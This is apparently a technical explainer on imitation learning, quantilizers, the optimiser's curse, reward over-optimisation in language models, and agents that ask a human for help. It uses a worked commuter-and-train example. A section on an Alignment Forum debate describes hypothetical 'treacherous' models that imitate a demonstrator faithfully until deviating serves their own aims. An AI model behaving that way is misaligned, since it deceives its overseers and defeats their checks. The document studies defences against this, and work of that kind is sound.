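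A copier working from a particular record can still earn more or less than the person by chance. Suppose a morning trip is worth 10 to the commuter, a noon trip 8 and an evening trip 5, so that the commuter's own choices earn 8.40 on average. A copier with the record of 44, 34 and 22 trips earns 8.22 on average, a gap of 0.18. Across records of n trips, the standard deviation of this gap is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the value of a single choice by the commuter. Here σ is 1.91, so the standard deviation of the gap is 0.19 for 100 trips. Since σ is never more than half the payoff range R, the standard deviation of the gap is at most R/(2√n), however many options there are.

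The copier loses nothing compared with the commuter, but both have a regret of 1.60 compared with always taking the morning train. Copying makes sense for an agent that doesn't know what the options are worth, or doesn't trust its own estimates.

Copying also makes sense only if the agent takes the person's place. In the ticket example, the commuter still chooses the train. An assistant that draws its booking from p̂ matches the commuter's choice only 38% of the time on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while always booking the morning train succeeds 50% of the time. A similar problem arises if the commuter takes the noon train because of dentist's appointments that the assistant can't see. An assistant that copies the commuter books the noon train as often as the commuter takes it, but on the wrong days.

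### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a person visits 20 restaurants equally often, and an agent must reserve a table at one of them before the person decides. Any reservation has a 5% chance of being right. In a record of 100 visits, the most visited restaurant will typically have nine or ten. The plug-in rule picks that restaurant and puts the chance of being right at 9% or 10%, nearly twice the true chance.

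*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed this effect for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by estimated value. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example. Three alternatives are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 alternatives, the figure would be about 2.04. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler fixed an error in their simulation in a *Correction to* the paper (2007).

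The estimates do not have to be biased for this to happen. As before, V is an action's true value, V̂ its estimated value, a* the best action and â the action the agent takes. If every estimate is unbiased, then

average V̂(â) ≥ V(a*) ≥ average V(â).

The first step is Kleywegt and Shapiro's result about the highest estimate, and the second holds because no action is better than a*. The expected disappointment is the difference between the two ends, and the expected regret is the difference between V(a*) and the right-hand end. Expected regret is therefore never larger than expected disappointment, and it can be much smaller. In the restaurant example, the regret is zero because all reservations are equally good.

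Correcting an inflated estimate is therefore a separate task from choosing better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) observes that most papers on such corrections don't address whether they serve the decision maker's objective, and that common corrections make the estimate more variable.

The winner's curse can produce large estimated gains where none exist. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city, so researchers often use a statistical model both to choose the assignment and to estimate how well it works. Bastani and colleagues built their data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to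 75% that earlier studies had reported for real programs.

Evaluating the choice on a second sample corrects this when the errors are pure sampling noise, as they are for an agent that compares a fixed list of actions by counting. But many statistical models are designed to pull estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Two such models, trained on separate samples, can make the same errors in the same places, and an optimiser tends to choose the actions that those errors make look better. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* had used a model to evaluate their decisions in this way. The reported gains were not necessarily all spurious. After receiving this criticism, the team whose method Bastani and colleagues had simulated estimated the benefit without such a model and established gains.

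### Quantilizing

Optimising becomes more dangerous when the agent's score leaves out something the person cares about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed a safer design called the quantilizer. It keeps the best-scoring options that together make up a fraction q of the person's choices, then picks one at random, in proportion to how often the person chooses it.

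Suppose the assistant scores trains by price alone, and the evening train is the cheapest, followed by the noon train. With q = 0.4, the quantilizer draws from the cheapest 0.4 of the commuter's probability. The evening train provides 0.2 and the noon train provides the other 0.2, so it takes each of them half the time. With q = 1 it would copy the commuter, and with q = 0.2 or less it would always take the evening train, as an optimiser would.

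Now suppose the evening train has a cost that the score leaves out, such as a missed family dinner, which we count as 1. The commuter's average cost is 0.2, the quantilizer's is 0.5 and the optimiser's is 1. The quantilizer's cost is 2.5 times the commuter's, or 1/q. Taylor proved that it can never be more than that:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the person,

for every cost function c(x) that is never negative.

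The key step, set out by Carey (2019) in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, is that the quantilizer takes option x with probability Q(x) no greater than p(x)/q. Options above the cut-off have probability p(x)/q, those below it have zero, and the option at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. Since that option and the ones above it have a total probability of at least q under p, the remainder can't exceed p(x)/q either. Multiplying Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q by c(x) and summing over all options gives the guarantee, which applies even to costs that nobody has thought of, provided the person seldom incurs them.

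No other rule achieves a higher score under the same guarantee. As *When to use quantilization* explains, if a rule takes some option more than 1/q times as often as the person does, the entire hidden cost might fall on that option. So every rule with this guarantee must give each option a probability of at most p(x)/q, and it scores highest by raising the best-scoring options to that limit first. A rule that maximises a weighted sum of score and similarity to the person lacks this guarantee, because it usually picks a single option.

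In practice the agent has p̂ instead of p, and its probabilities are at most p̂(x)/q. Since p̂ is unbiased, Taylor's guarantee still holds on average for any cost function fixed in advance. For a particular record, if no cost exceeds C,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × (person's expected cost + C × total variation distance).

The division by q therefore applies to the estimation error as well, so q = 0.05 multiplies both terms by 20. Suppose a person makes a harmful choice once in 1,000 times, and it scores very highly. The harmful choice appears at least twice in about a quarter of records of 1,000 choices. If it appears exactly twice, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 makes it 4% of the time, 40 times as often as the person.

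The number of samples needed grows with 1/q². The set bound guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.05 for the commuter after 958 trips, with 95% confidence. To keep the error at 0.05 after multiplying it by 20, the assistant needs 400 times as many trips, or about 383,000. With too few trips, a quantilizer acts as an optimiser. If n = 100 and q = 0.01, for example, it repeats the best-scoring choice in the record.

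The guarantee also depends on the hidden effects being losses. Suppose a person chooses equally often between two options, one with a hidden gain of 100 and the other with a hidden loss of 100. The person breaks even on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may always take the harmful option. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either copying or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

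Carey also tried the methods on three simulated tasks where the score differed from true performance. The optimisers got high scores but low true performance in all three, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the copier on a task where a one-legged robot hops forward. It had 3,835 recordings of people to learn from, so the top 1% was about 38 of them. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. The copiers and quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the distributions in the theory, so the experiment is a rather loose test of the guarantee.

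### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback optimise against a score estimated from people's ratings of a starting model's answers. True quality often rises at first and then falls while the score keeps rising, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

Part of the cause is that the model moves away from the answers that people rated. Write p for the distribution of answers from the starting model, Q for the distribution after training, and e for the root-mean-square error of the score on answers drawn from p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on answers drawn from Q is at most

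e × √C, where C = Σ Q(x)²/p(x).

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) analyses over-optimisation through this quantity, the coverage coefficient, which lets us compare the three uses of a model. C is 1 for a copier, at most 1/q for a quantilizer, and 1/p(x), which has no upper limit, for an agent that always takes the same option x.

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty proportional to the relative entropy D(Q‖p). Huang and colleagues prove that this is too weak. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a hundred. This adds 100 to C but only about 0.09 to the relative entropy, because the 10,000-fold increase enters the relative entropy through its logarithm. The penalty therefore does little to prevent the increase, even if the score is badly wrong about that answer.

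Huang and colleagues therefore penalise C itself by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on rated pairs without fitting a separate score. The amount of data they need depends on how well the ratings cover the good answers, whereas older methods need ratings that cover every model that training might produce. They conclude that over-optimisation comes partly from algorithms that use their data badly, not only from a shortage of data. Their guarantee assumes that raters follow the logit formula, and they prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences of arbitrary form.

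A simpler way to optimise is best-of-N sampling, in which the starting model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return an answer only if it is among the N draws, so its probability is at most N·p(x), much as with a quantilizer at q = 1/N. The average error of the score on the returned answer is then at most e√N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the regret grows at this rate and is at least about 0.17·e√N.

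The benefit of sampling more answers grows far more slowly than the bound on the error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the true quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, even when the score measures quality perfectly. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the expected quality from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the bound on the error rises tenfold. If the score has errors of this kind, sampling more answers eventually makes the result worse.

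*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) splits the bound on regret into an error that shrinks as people label more answers and a coverage factor that can be arbitrarily large. It then chooses which answers to have labelled so that the coverage factor stays small. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models on different parts of the data and scores each answer by the lowest of their estimates, which is one of many cautious rules.

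### Copying, and asking when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) also takes a minimum over several models, but for an agent that copies. The agent acts in a world that never resets, and it can hand any decision back to the person it imitates (the demonstrator). Instead of a single estimate p̂, it starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

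At each step, the imitator keeps only the models with the most weight. A model stays in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these top models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

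Suppose two models of the commuter remain, one with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the morning, noon and evening trains, and the other with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator takes each train with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and asks the commuter with the remaining probability of 0.1. If the first model is true, the evening train's total probability is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12, below the commuter's own 0.2, and the morning train's is 0.55, above the commuter's 0.5. As long as the true model is among the top models, no action can become more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were choosing, where θ is the probability of asking. This factor approaches 1 as the models come to agree, while a quantilizer's stays at 1/q.

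Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays among the top ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the sum of θ³ over all time has a finite expected value, of at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this form and lead to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

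Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that the true model stays among the top ones and the imitator still causes an event that the demonstrator would almost never cause. It assumes that the world reacts in the same way whoever picks the action. The bound goes to zero as the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound drops to 1% only if the demonstrator's probability is below about 1 in 10^1,600,000. In practice, the theorem is informative only about events the demonstrator would never cause, for which the bound is zero.

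The algorithm does far better than its bounds in a small simulation. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if their recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ is of order 10⁵⁰ here, which is too large to be useful for so short a run.

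In this simulation, the imitator's list of models included the true demonstrator, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic in many settings. They also give no general advice on choosing α, which should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than w, and w is unknown.

### The debate on the Alignment Forum

Cohen presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that a learning process may select a model with aims of its own. Such a treacherous model would predict the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction served its aims. The imitator guards against this by asking for help whenever the predictions of plausible models differ.

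Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that this might take far too many queries. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, only one of which is right, and N decisions. On each decision a different wrong model disagrees with the rest, except on one unknown decision where all the wrong models agree on a disastrous action. The imitator can't tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to make a query every time. The number of queries then grows like 1/w, and Christiano put w below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a detailed model of a human.

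Cohen agreed that the dependence on w could be no better than this in the worst case, and that the proven bound is worse. But he thought the example far-fetched, because most wrong models would be wrong about almost everything. Each early query would therefore eliminate a large share of them, and the number of queries would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, it would depend on the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one. Cohen considered it acceptable for the number of queries to grow in proportion to this ratio.

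Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for a demonstrator who never randomises between two actions. Suppose the treacherous models have total weight at most m and the true model has weight at least w. The agent acts alone if all the remaining models predict the same action, or if the models predicting one action outweigh the others by more than m, since treacherous models alone could not produce that lead. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. While the remaining models have much more weight than m, each query eliminates about half of that weight. Later, each query eliminates at least one model of weight w or more. The total is roughly log(1/m) + m/w queries, which is about 7 + 10 = 17 when m = 0.01 and w = 0.001.

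Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for demonstrators who don't randomise, and expected something like (m/w)² for those who do. The disagreement moved to the size of m/w. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because a treacherous model might take 100 fewer bits to describe than the true one. Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model would take more bits, since it has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, for instance if it generates that part by running something simpler. Neither had a proof, and the practical value of the approach depends heavily on the size of m/w.

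A second objection concerned accuracy. Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a small percentage of the demonstrator's, and suspected that halving that percentage would at least double the number of queries. Cohen doubted that any method could do better, and had not proved that his algorithm does even that well. The closest result in the paper has a constant factor of about 40 and depends on w. Cohen was 75% confident that the proof technique was at fault, not the algorithm.

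The question matters because of a third objection, that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers will prefer any method that can. Cohen agreed, but said the paper deals only with prediction, which is one part of an intelligent agent and can be combined with planning. Another suggestion is to have many imitators work together on one task, as a large staff would. But a single bad decision by any of them might then ruin the result, so with N imitators the excess risk of each has to be no more than about 1/N.

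## What changes when there are many situations or many steps?

A commuter's choice of train usually depends on the day. On a wet Monday with a late meeting, the probabilities of the morning, noon and evening trains might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and on a dry Friday 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An assistant that can see the weekday, the weather and the diary needs a separate count for each combination, so it has to divide its recorded trips among them, which makes each estimate less accurate. Decisions may also be linked, so that a mistake today changes the situation the assistant faces tomorrow, which can increase the value lost to each error.

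### Separate counts for each situation

Write q(s) for the share of occasions on which situation s arises, and |S| for the number of situations. A record of n choices contains about n·q(s) choices from situation s, so the expected L1 distance there is at most about √((k − 1)/(n·q(s))). If we weight each situation by how often it arises, the average L1 distance is at most about

Σ q(s) · √((k − 1)/(n·q(s))) = √((k − 1)/n) · Σ √q(s).

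The sum Σ √q(s) is at most √|S|, which it reaches when all situations are equally common. The bound is then √((k − 1)·|S|/n), the same as for a person with one choice distribution and n/|S| recorded choices.

Suppose the assistant distinguishes 50 situations and has 1,000 recorded trips. Ten common situations make up 90% of occasions, and forty rare ones make up the other 10%.

| Situations | Share of occasions, each | Recorded trips, each | Bound on expected L1 distance | Chance of never appearing in the record |
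|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 common | 9% | about 90 | 0.15 | practically none |
| 40 rare | 0.25% | about 2.5 | 0.89 | 8% |

The average over all occasions is 0.22, compared with 0.32 if all 50 situations were equally common. It is lower in the uneven case because the assistant has most of its data where it acts most often, though its estimate in a rare situation is close to useless.

About three of the forty rare situations never appear in the record, and together these three make up 0.8% of occasions. A situation adds most to this share when its probability is about 1/n, because it is then common enough to matter but n observations still miss it about 37% of the time. However the probabilities are spread, unseen situations make up at most about 0.37·|S|/n of occasions on average, or 1.8% here. The assistant has no data on an unseen situation and may lose up to R in it, but these losses add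 at most 0.008·R to its average regret in this example.

A guarantee for every situation at once is harder to get. If the assistant divides a failure probability of 0.05 among the 50 situations, the set bound limits the L1 distance to 0.44 in a situation with 90 recorded trips. With four trips or fewer, the bound is above 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so it doesn't rule out any distribution.

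The assistant can do better if it only needs a guarantee on its average regret. It can treat a whole plan, with one ticket for each situation, as a single action. There are 4⁵⁰ such plans, but the earlier bound over listed actions depends only on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 69. Keeping the average regret below 0.1 with 95% confidence therefore requires about 14,600 trips, compared with 1,015 for a single situation.

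### One wrong turn

Suppose an agent drives a van along a person's usual route, which has 20 junctions. The person always takes the same turning at each junction, and every correct turning is worth 1. If the agent takes a wrong turning, the van enters streets that the person never used, so the agent has no data there and earns nothing more.

If the agent makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each junction, it loses 1.97 of the possible 20 on average. On a route with 40 junctions it loses 7.2, nearly four times as much. If the agent could always get back to the route before the next junction, it would lose only 0.2 on the shorter route and 0.4 on the longer one.

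Let H be the number of steps, and suppose the probability of a mistake at each step is at most e. A mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, up to H of them, so each step adds at most He to the loss. Over H steps, the total loss is at most H²e.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extends this bound to people whose choices vary. The payoff at each step lies between 0 and 1, and e is now the total variation distance between the agent's and the person's choice distributions, averaged over the situations the person visits. Random draws from two distributions can be paired so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance. The agent and the person therefore face the same situations until their draws first differ, and from then on the agent loses at most 1 per step.

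### What counting achieves over many steps

Behaviour cloning means copying a person's choices from recordings, without further contact with the person or the environment. The basic learner that Rajaraman and colleagues study applies the empirical-frequency model separately to each situation at each step. It has N recorded runs of H steps each. If a situation appears in the recordings, the learner draws an option from the observed frequencies. Otherwise, it picks one at random.

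If the person always makes the same choice in a given situation, a single observation reveals that choice. The agent can go wrong only in unseen situations, which have a total probability of at most 4|S|/(9N) at each step, on average over possible records. Multiplying by H² gives

expected loss ≤ 4|S|H²/(9N).

With 50 situations, 20 steps and 10,000 recorded runs, the agent loses at most 0.89 out of a possible 20.

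People whose choices vary are harder to analyse. The total variation distance shrinks only like 1/√N, so the bound H²e gives a much worse result. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this bound with an argument like the one for copying in a single decision, where the agent matches the person on average. They imagine an agent that, in each situation, repeats the choice made in the first recorded run to reach that situation. Averaged over all records, this agent earns the same as one that draws its choices from the recorded frequencies. A second imagined agent does the same but asks the person what to do in any situation that no recorded run reached. They prove that, on average, this second agent earns exactly what the person earns. The two agents differ only after reaching an unseen situation, so the expected loss is at most of order |S|H² log N / N.

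No learner can do much better from recordings alone. In the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues construct, many situations each have a probability of about 1/N, so N runs miss a sizeable share of them. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end with no further payoff. Every learner then loses value of at least order |S|H²/N, even if the person always makes the same choice in a given situation. The same bound holds for a learner that has no recordings but can act in N runs and ask the person what to do at each step. It can't learn more in a run than it would by following the person, because leaving the person's path leads to the dead end.

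A learner can do better if it knows the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each choice leads to each new situation. In the van example, this is like having a map. The learner splits the recordings into two halves. It copies the person wherever the first half shows what to do. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that it reaches each situation about as often as the person does in the second half. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that this reduces the growth from H² to H^(3/2), but only for a person who never varies.

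| What the learner has | Person always makes the same choice in a given situation | Person's choices vary |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | \|S\|H²/N | \|S\|H² log N / N |
| Recordings and known dynamics | \|S\|H^(3/2)/N | \|S\|H² log N / N, with no proven gain |

The table gives upper bounds on the expected loss, without constants. A follow-up paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), proves that H^(3/2) is the right order with known dynamics when there are at least three situations. For 20 steps, H^(3/2) is about 4.5 times smaller than H^2. The paper also shows that knowing the person's choices are optimal can reduce the loss further. With that knowledge, exactly three situations and a payoff only at the end, the loss need not grow with H at all.

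An agent that doesn't know the dynamics may be able to learn them by acting in the environment, without asking the person anything. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that this helps most when the agent has few recordings compared with the number of environments it has to consider.

### When the loss need not grow with the square of H

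One factor of H in these bounds comes from adding up payoffs over the run, and the other comes from keeping separate counts at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows what happens when either source is absent.

Suppose the agent has a list of candidate rules, each of which assigns one option to every situation, and the person follows one of them. A rule that departs from the person's choices somewhere in a share d of runs agrees with all N recordings with probability (1 − d)^N, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000. Enough recordings therefore eliminate every rule that often departs from the person's, and the agent's loss is at most the range of the total payoff times the share of runs in which it departs at all. Foster and colleagues prove a bound that also allows for candidate rules involving chance:

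regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where R is now the range of the total payoff over a run, and |Π| is the number of candidate rules.

If the same rule applies at every step, there are k^|S| candidate rules, and H affects the bound only through R. With 50 situations, three options, 10,000 runs and a total payoff between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 0.047 with 95% confidence, however long each run is. If every step pays up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H. If the person may also follow a different rule at each step, ln |Π| grows with H too, which brings back the H² factor from Rajaraman and colleagues. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) names the same two conditions, limited total payoff and shared parameters, in its review of the subject.

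Foster and colleagues prove that if the person's choices vary, the regret may shrink only like 1/√N. This is consistent with the average of order 1/N for counting, because lucky records offset unlucky ones in that average, as they do in a single decision. With payoffs of up to 1 at every step, some cases require on the order of H² runs for any method, even with one shared rule and permission to ask the person. If no single choice changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount, the required number of runs grows only in proportion to H.

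Foster and colleagues also trained neural networks to copy experts in four simulated tasks. Normalised regret didn't rise noticeably with H for a walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for closing a sequence of brackets, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex rule.

These results assume that the agent's candidate rules include the person's, which can fail if, for example, a driver responds to traffic that the agent can't see. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested behaviour cloning in tasks where this assumption fails because the learner can't observe everything. Errors grew strongly with H, but less strongly when the learner could query the expert during its own runs. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that a model of the wrong form may be a more basic cause of the growth than sampling error.

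The number of recordings required can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, if the agent is supposed to copy what the person intends, without the slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who slips with probability η at each step. After a slip, a recording may contain no information about the rest of the intended route. With η = 0.1, about 12% of runs over 20 junctions are free of slips, but only about one in 38,000 is over 100 junctions. In the worst case, the number of recordings required grows like (1 − η)^(−H). If the learner can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the number grows only like a power of H, because a slip in an answer doesn't divert the run. Sriraman and colleagues prove this for a known pattern of slips, then extend it to unknown slips when the intended choices never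 vary. In their experiments on addition and school mathematics, learners that asked did much better than pure copiers when the expert was noisy.

Other recent work changes the assumptions. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, assume that the long-run value of every choice is a weighted sum of known features. They do not require the person to follow any rule on the agent's list, since human behaviour may change over time or depend on hidden facts. Under this assumption, they prove that their learner can match the person within ε using on the order of 1/ε² observations. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, consider continuous actions, such as steering angles, that the agent rounds to a finite list. Rounding adds an error that more recordings do not remove, but this error grows only like a power of H if small disturbances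 die out and the person acts similarly in similar situations.

### Planning around a person

An agent that plans, rather than copies, has to predict how a person's choices will change its own future situations. For example, when the assistant books a week of travel, the train the commuter takes on Monday determines where Tuesday's trip begins. The assistant uses p̂ to predict Monday's choice, then uses it again to predict Tuesday's choice from each possible starting place, and so on through the week. It chooses the plan with the highest estimated total value.

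To see how the errors add up, replace the true probabilities with the estimated ones, one step at a time. Let e be the largest L1 distance in any situation, and let each step pay between 0 and 1. At step t, the current and remaining payoffs have a range of at most H − t + 1, so the replacement changes the plan's value by at most (H − t + 1)·e/2. Adding up all H steps gives an error of at most H(H + 1)·e/4. As in a single decision, the regret is at most twice the error in a plan's value:

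regret ≤ H(H + 1)/2 × e.

For H = 1, this is the earlier inequality with R = 1. For 20 steps, the multiplier is 210. To keep the regret below 2 out of a possible 20, the assistant needs an L1 distance of at most 0.0095 in every situation. With 50 situations and three trains, the set bound requires about 192,000 recorded choices per situation, compared with 1,740 for a single decision with the same relative loss.

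This bound covers the worst case, in which any one choice may determine all the later payoffs. If the person's current choice can never change the expected future total by more than D, the bound becomes H × D × e, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Both bounds assume that the agent's actions do not change the person's choice probabilities.

### Probably approximately aligned policies

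Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use the same chain from model error to loss of value to define alignment for an agent that acts for a whole society. Each member rates every possible state of the society on a fixed scale, and a formula combines the ratings into a single measure of welfare, such as an ordinary average or a mean that gives more weight to the worst off. Welfare t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

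A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is probably approximately aligned if, in every state, its expected future welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that an agent can compute such a policy if its world model p̂, which predicts the next state, satisfies

D(p‖p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8U²)

for every state and action. Here U is the range of the ratings, and D is the relative entropy. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 distance is then below ε(1 − γ)³/(2U).

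With γ = 0.95, the agent looks about 20 steps ahead, and if U = 1, total welfare has a range of 20. Keeping the loss to at most 2 requires a relative entropy below 0.000000008 and an L1 distance below 0.000125. This L1 limit is about 40 times as strict as the limit for a single plan, because the agent in the proof makes a new plan at every step and the errors in these plans can add up.

It would be hard to meet this condition with a model built by counting. The agent would have to smooth its counts to keep the divergence D(p‖p̂) finite. With smoothing and three possible outcomes, the divergence averages about 1/n after n observations, so the agent would need about 128 million observations of every action in every state. The theorem also allows infinitely many states. In practice, a world model would have to generalise from one state to another, and the theorem simply assumes that the model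 is accurate.

Computation is another obstacle. The agent evaluates its actions by sampling possible futures from the model, then possible continuations of each, and so on. In the same example, the theorem requires at least 144 levels of sampling, with trillions of outcomes for each action at each level. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the policy computable because the number of samples does not depend on the number of states, but no computer could carry out this calculation.

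They concede that the accuracy condition is hard to satisfy and propose a weaker goal. A policy is safe if, with high probability, every action it might take leads to states from which the best possible policy could still achieve acceptable welfare. An agent with a good enough model can apply this test to actions proposed by any other system and block those that fail. This rules out mistakes from which the society could not recover, though the remaining actions aren't necessarily good.

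### Handing a step to an advisor

Some environments contain irreversible mistakes, which an agent can't safely learn about by trial and error. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment with two actions. One yields a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

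Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state must take an optimal action with probability greater than some number ε. An advisor who meets these two conditions may still act quite poorly. If no action destroys long-run value, even an advisor who picks at random can meet them.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both the environment and the advisor's choice distribution, so the advisor's behaviour is itself evidence about what is safe. The agent proceeds as follows:

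1. It draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows that hypothesis's best plan for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks that every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action. If any does not, the agent delegates the step.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

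Unlike a copier, this agent can do much better than its advisor, because it uses the advisor's choices only to learn which actions are safe and how the environment works. Kosoy proves that its regret, averaged over the steps it looks ahead, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegated steps is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 16 times as far ahead, the bound on the average regret halves and the number of delegated steps roughly doubles.

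The other factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an advisor with ε = 0.1, and an environment where recoverable mistakes lose little, the agent must look about 550 billion steps ahead before the bound on its average regret falls to 0.1, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. With a probability of at least 80%, it would then delegate at most about 3.3 million of those steps. These are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm may do far better, but the theorem alone does not help choose a practical number of delegations.

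The assumption about the advisor matters more. The agent tests whether the advisor would ever take an action, so the guarantee no longer applies if the advisor makes a fatal mistake even once in a million steps. The agent's list must also include the true combination of environment and advisor.

Later work compares the agent with a mentor instead of the best possible policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that the agent can apply what it learns from a mentor in one situation to similar ones. It leaves open whether an agent with a single attempt, in an environment with irreversible actions, could keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than the number of steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that it can, even if the mentor is not optimal and the agent never observes its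 payoffs. For the comparison, the agent and the mentor run separately from the same starting state, so if the agent falls into a trap at the first step, its regret includes everything the mentor goes on to earn.

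## What if the person's choice depends on what the agent does?

So far the commuter has picked a train regardless of the ticket. In practice, a commuter with a noon ticket may take the noon train because of it. The choice distribution then depends on the action, so p(x) becomes p(x | a), the probability that the person chooses x when the agent takes action a.

Suppose the commuter takes the morning, noon and evening trains with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when holding a flexible ticket. With a morning ticket the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and with a noon ticket they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Booking the noon train is therefore worth 0.8 and booking the morning train 0.7. An assistant that has only bought flexible tickets has no data on the other tickets. If it assumes that the recorded shares apply to every ticket, it books the morning train, and a longer record of flexible tickets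 would not correct this error.

### Accuracy at two actions

The true value of an action is now V(a) = Σ p(x | a)·u(a,x). The proof of the central inequality still works, but its two error terms come from two different distributions. Write L1(a) for the L1 distance between the estimated and true responses to action a. Then

regret ≤ (R/2) × [L1(a*) + L1(â)].

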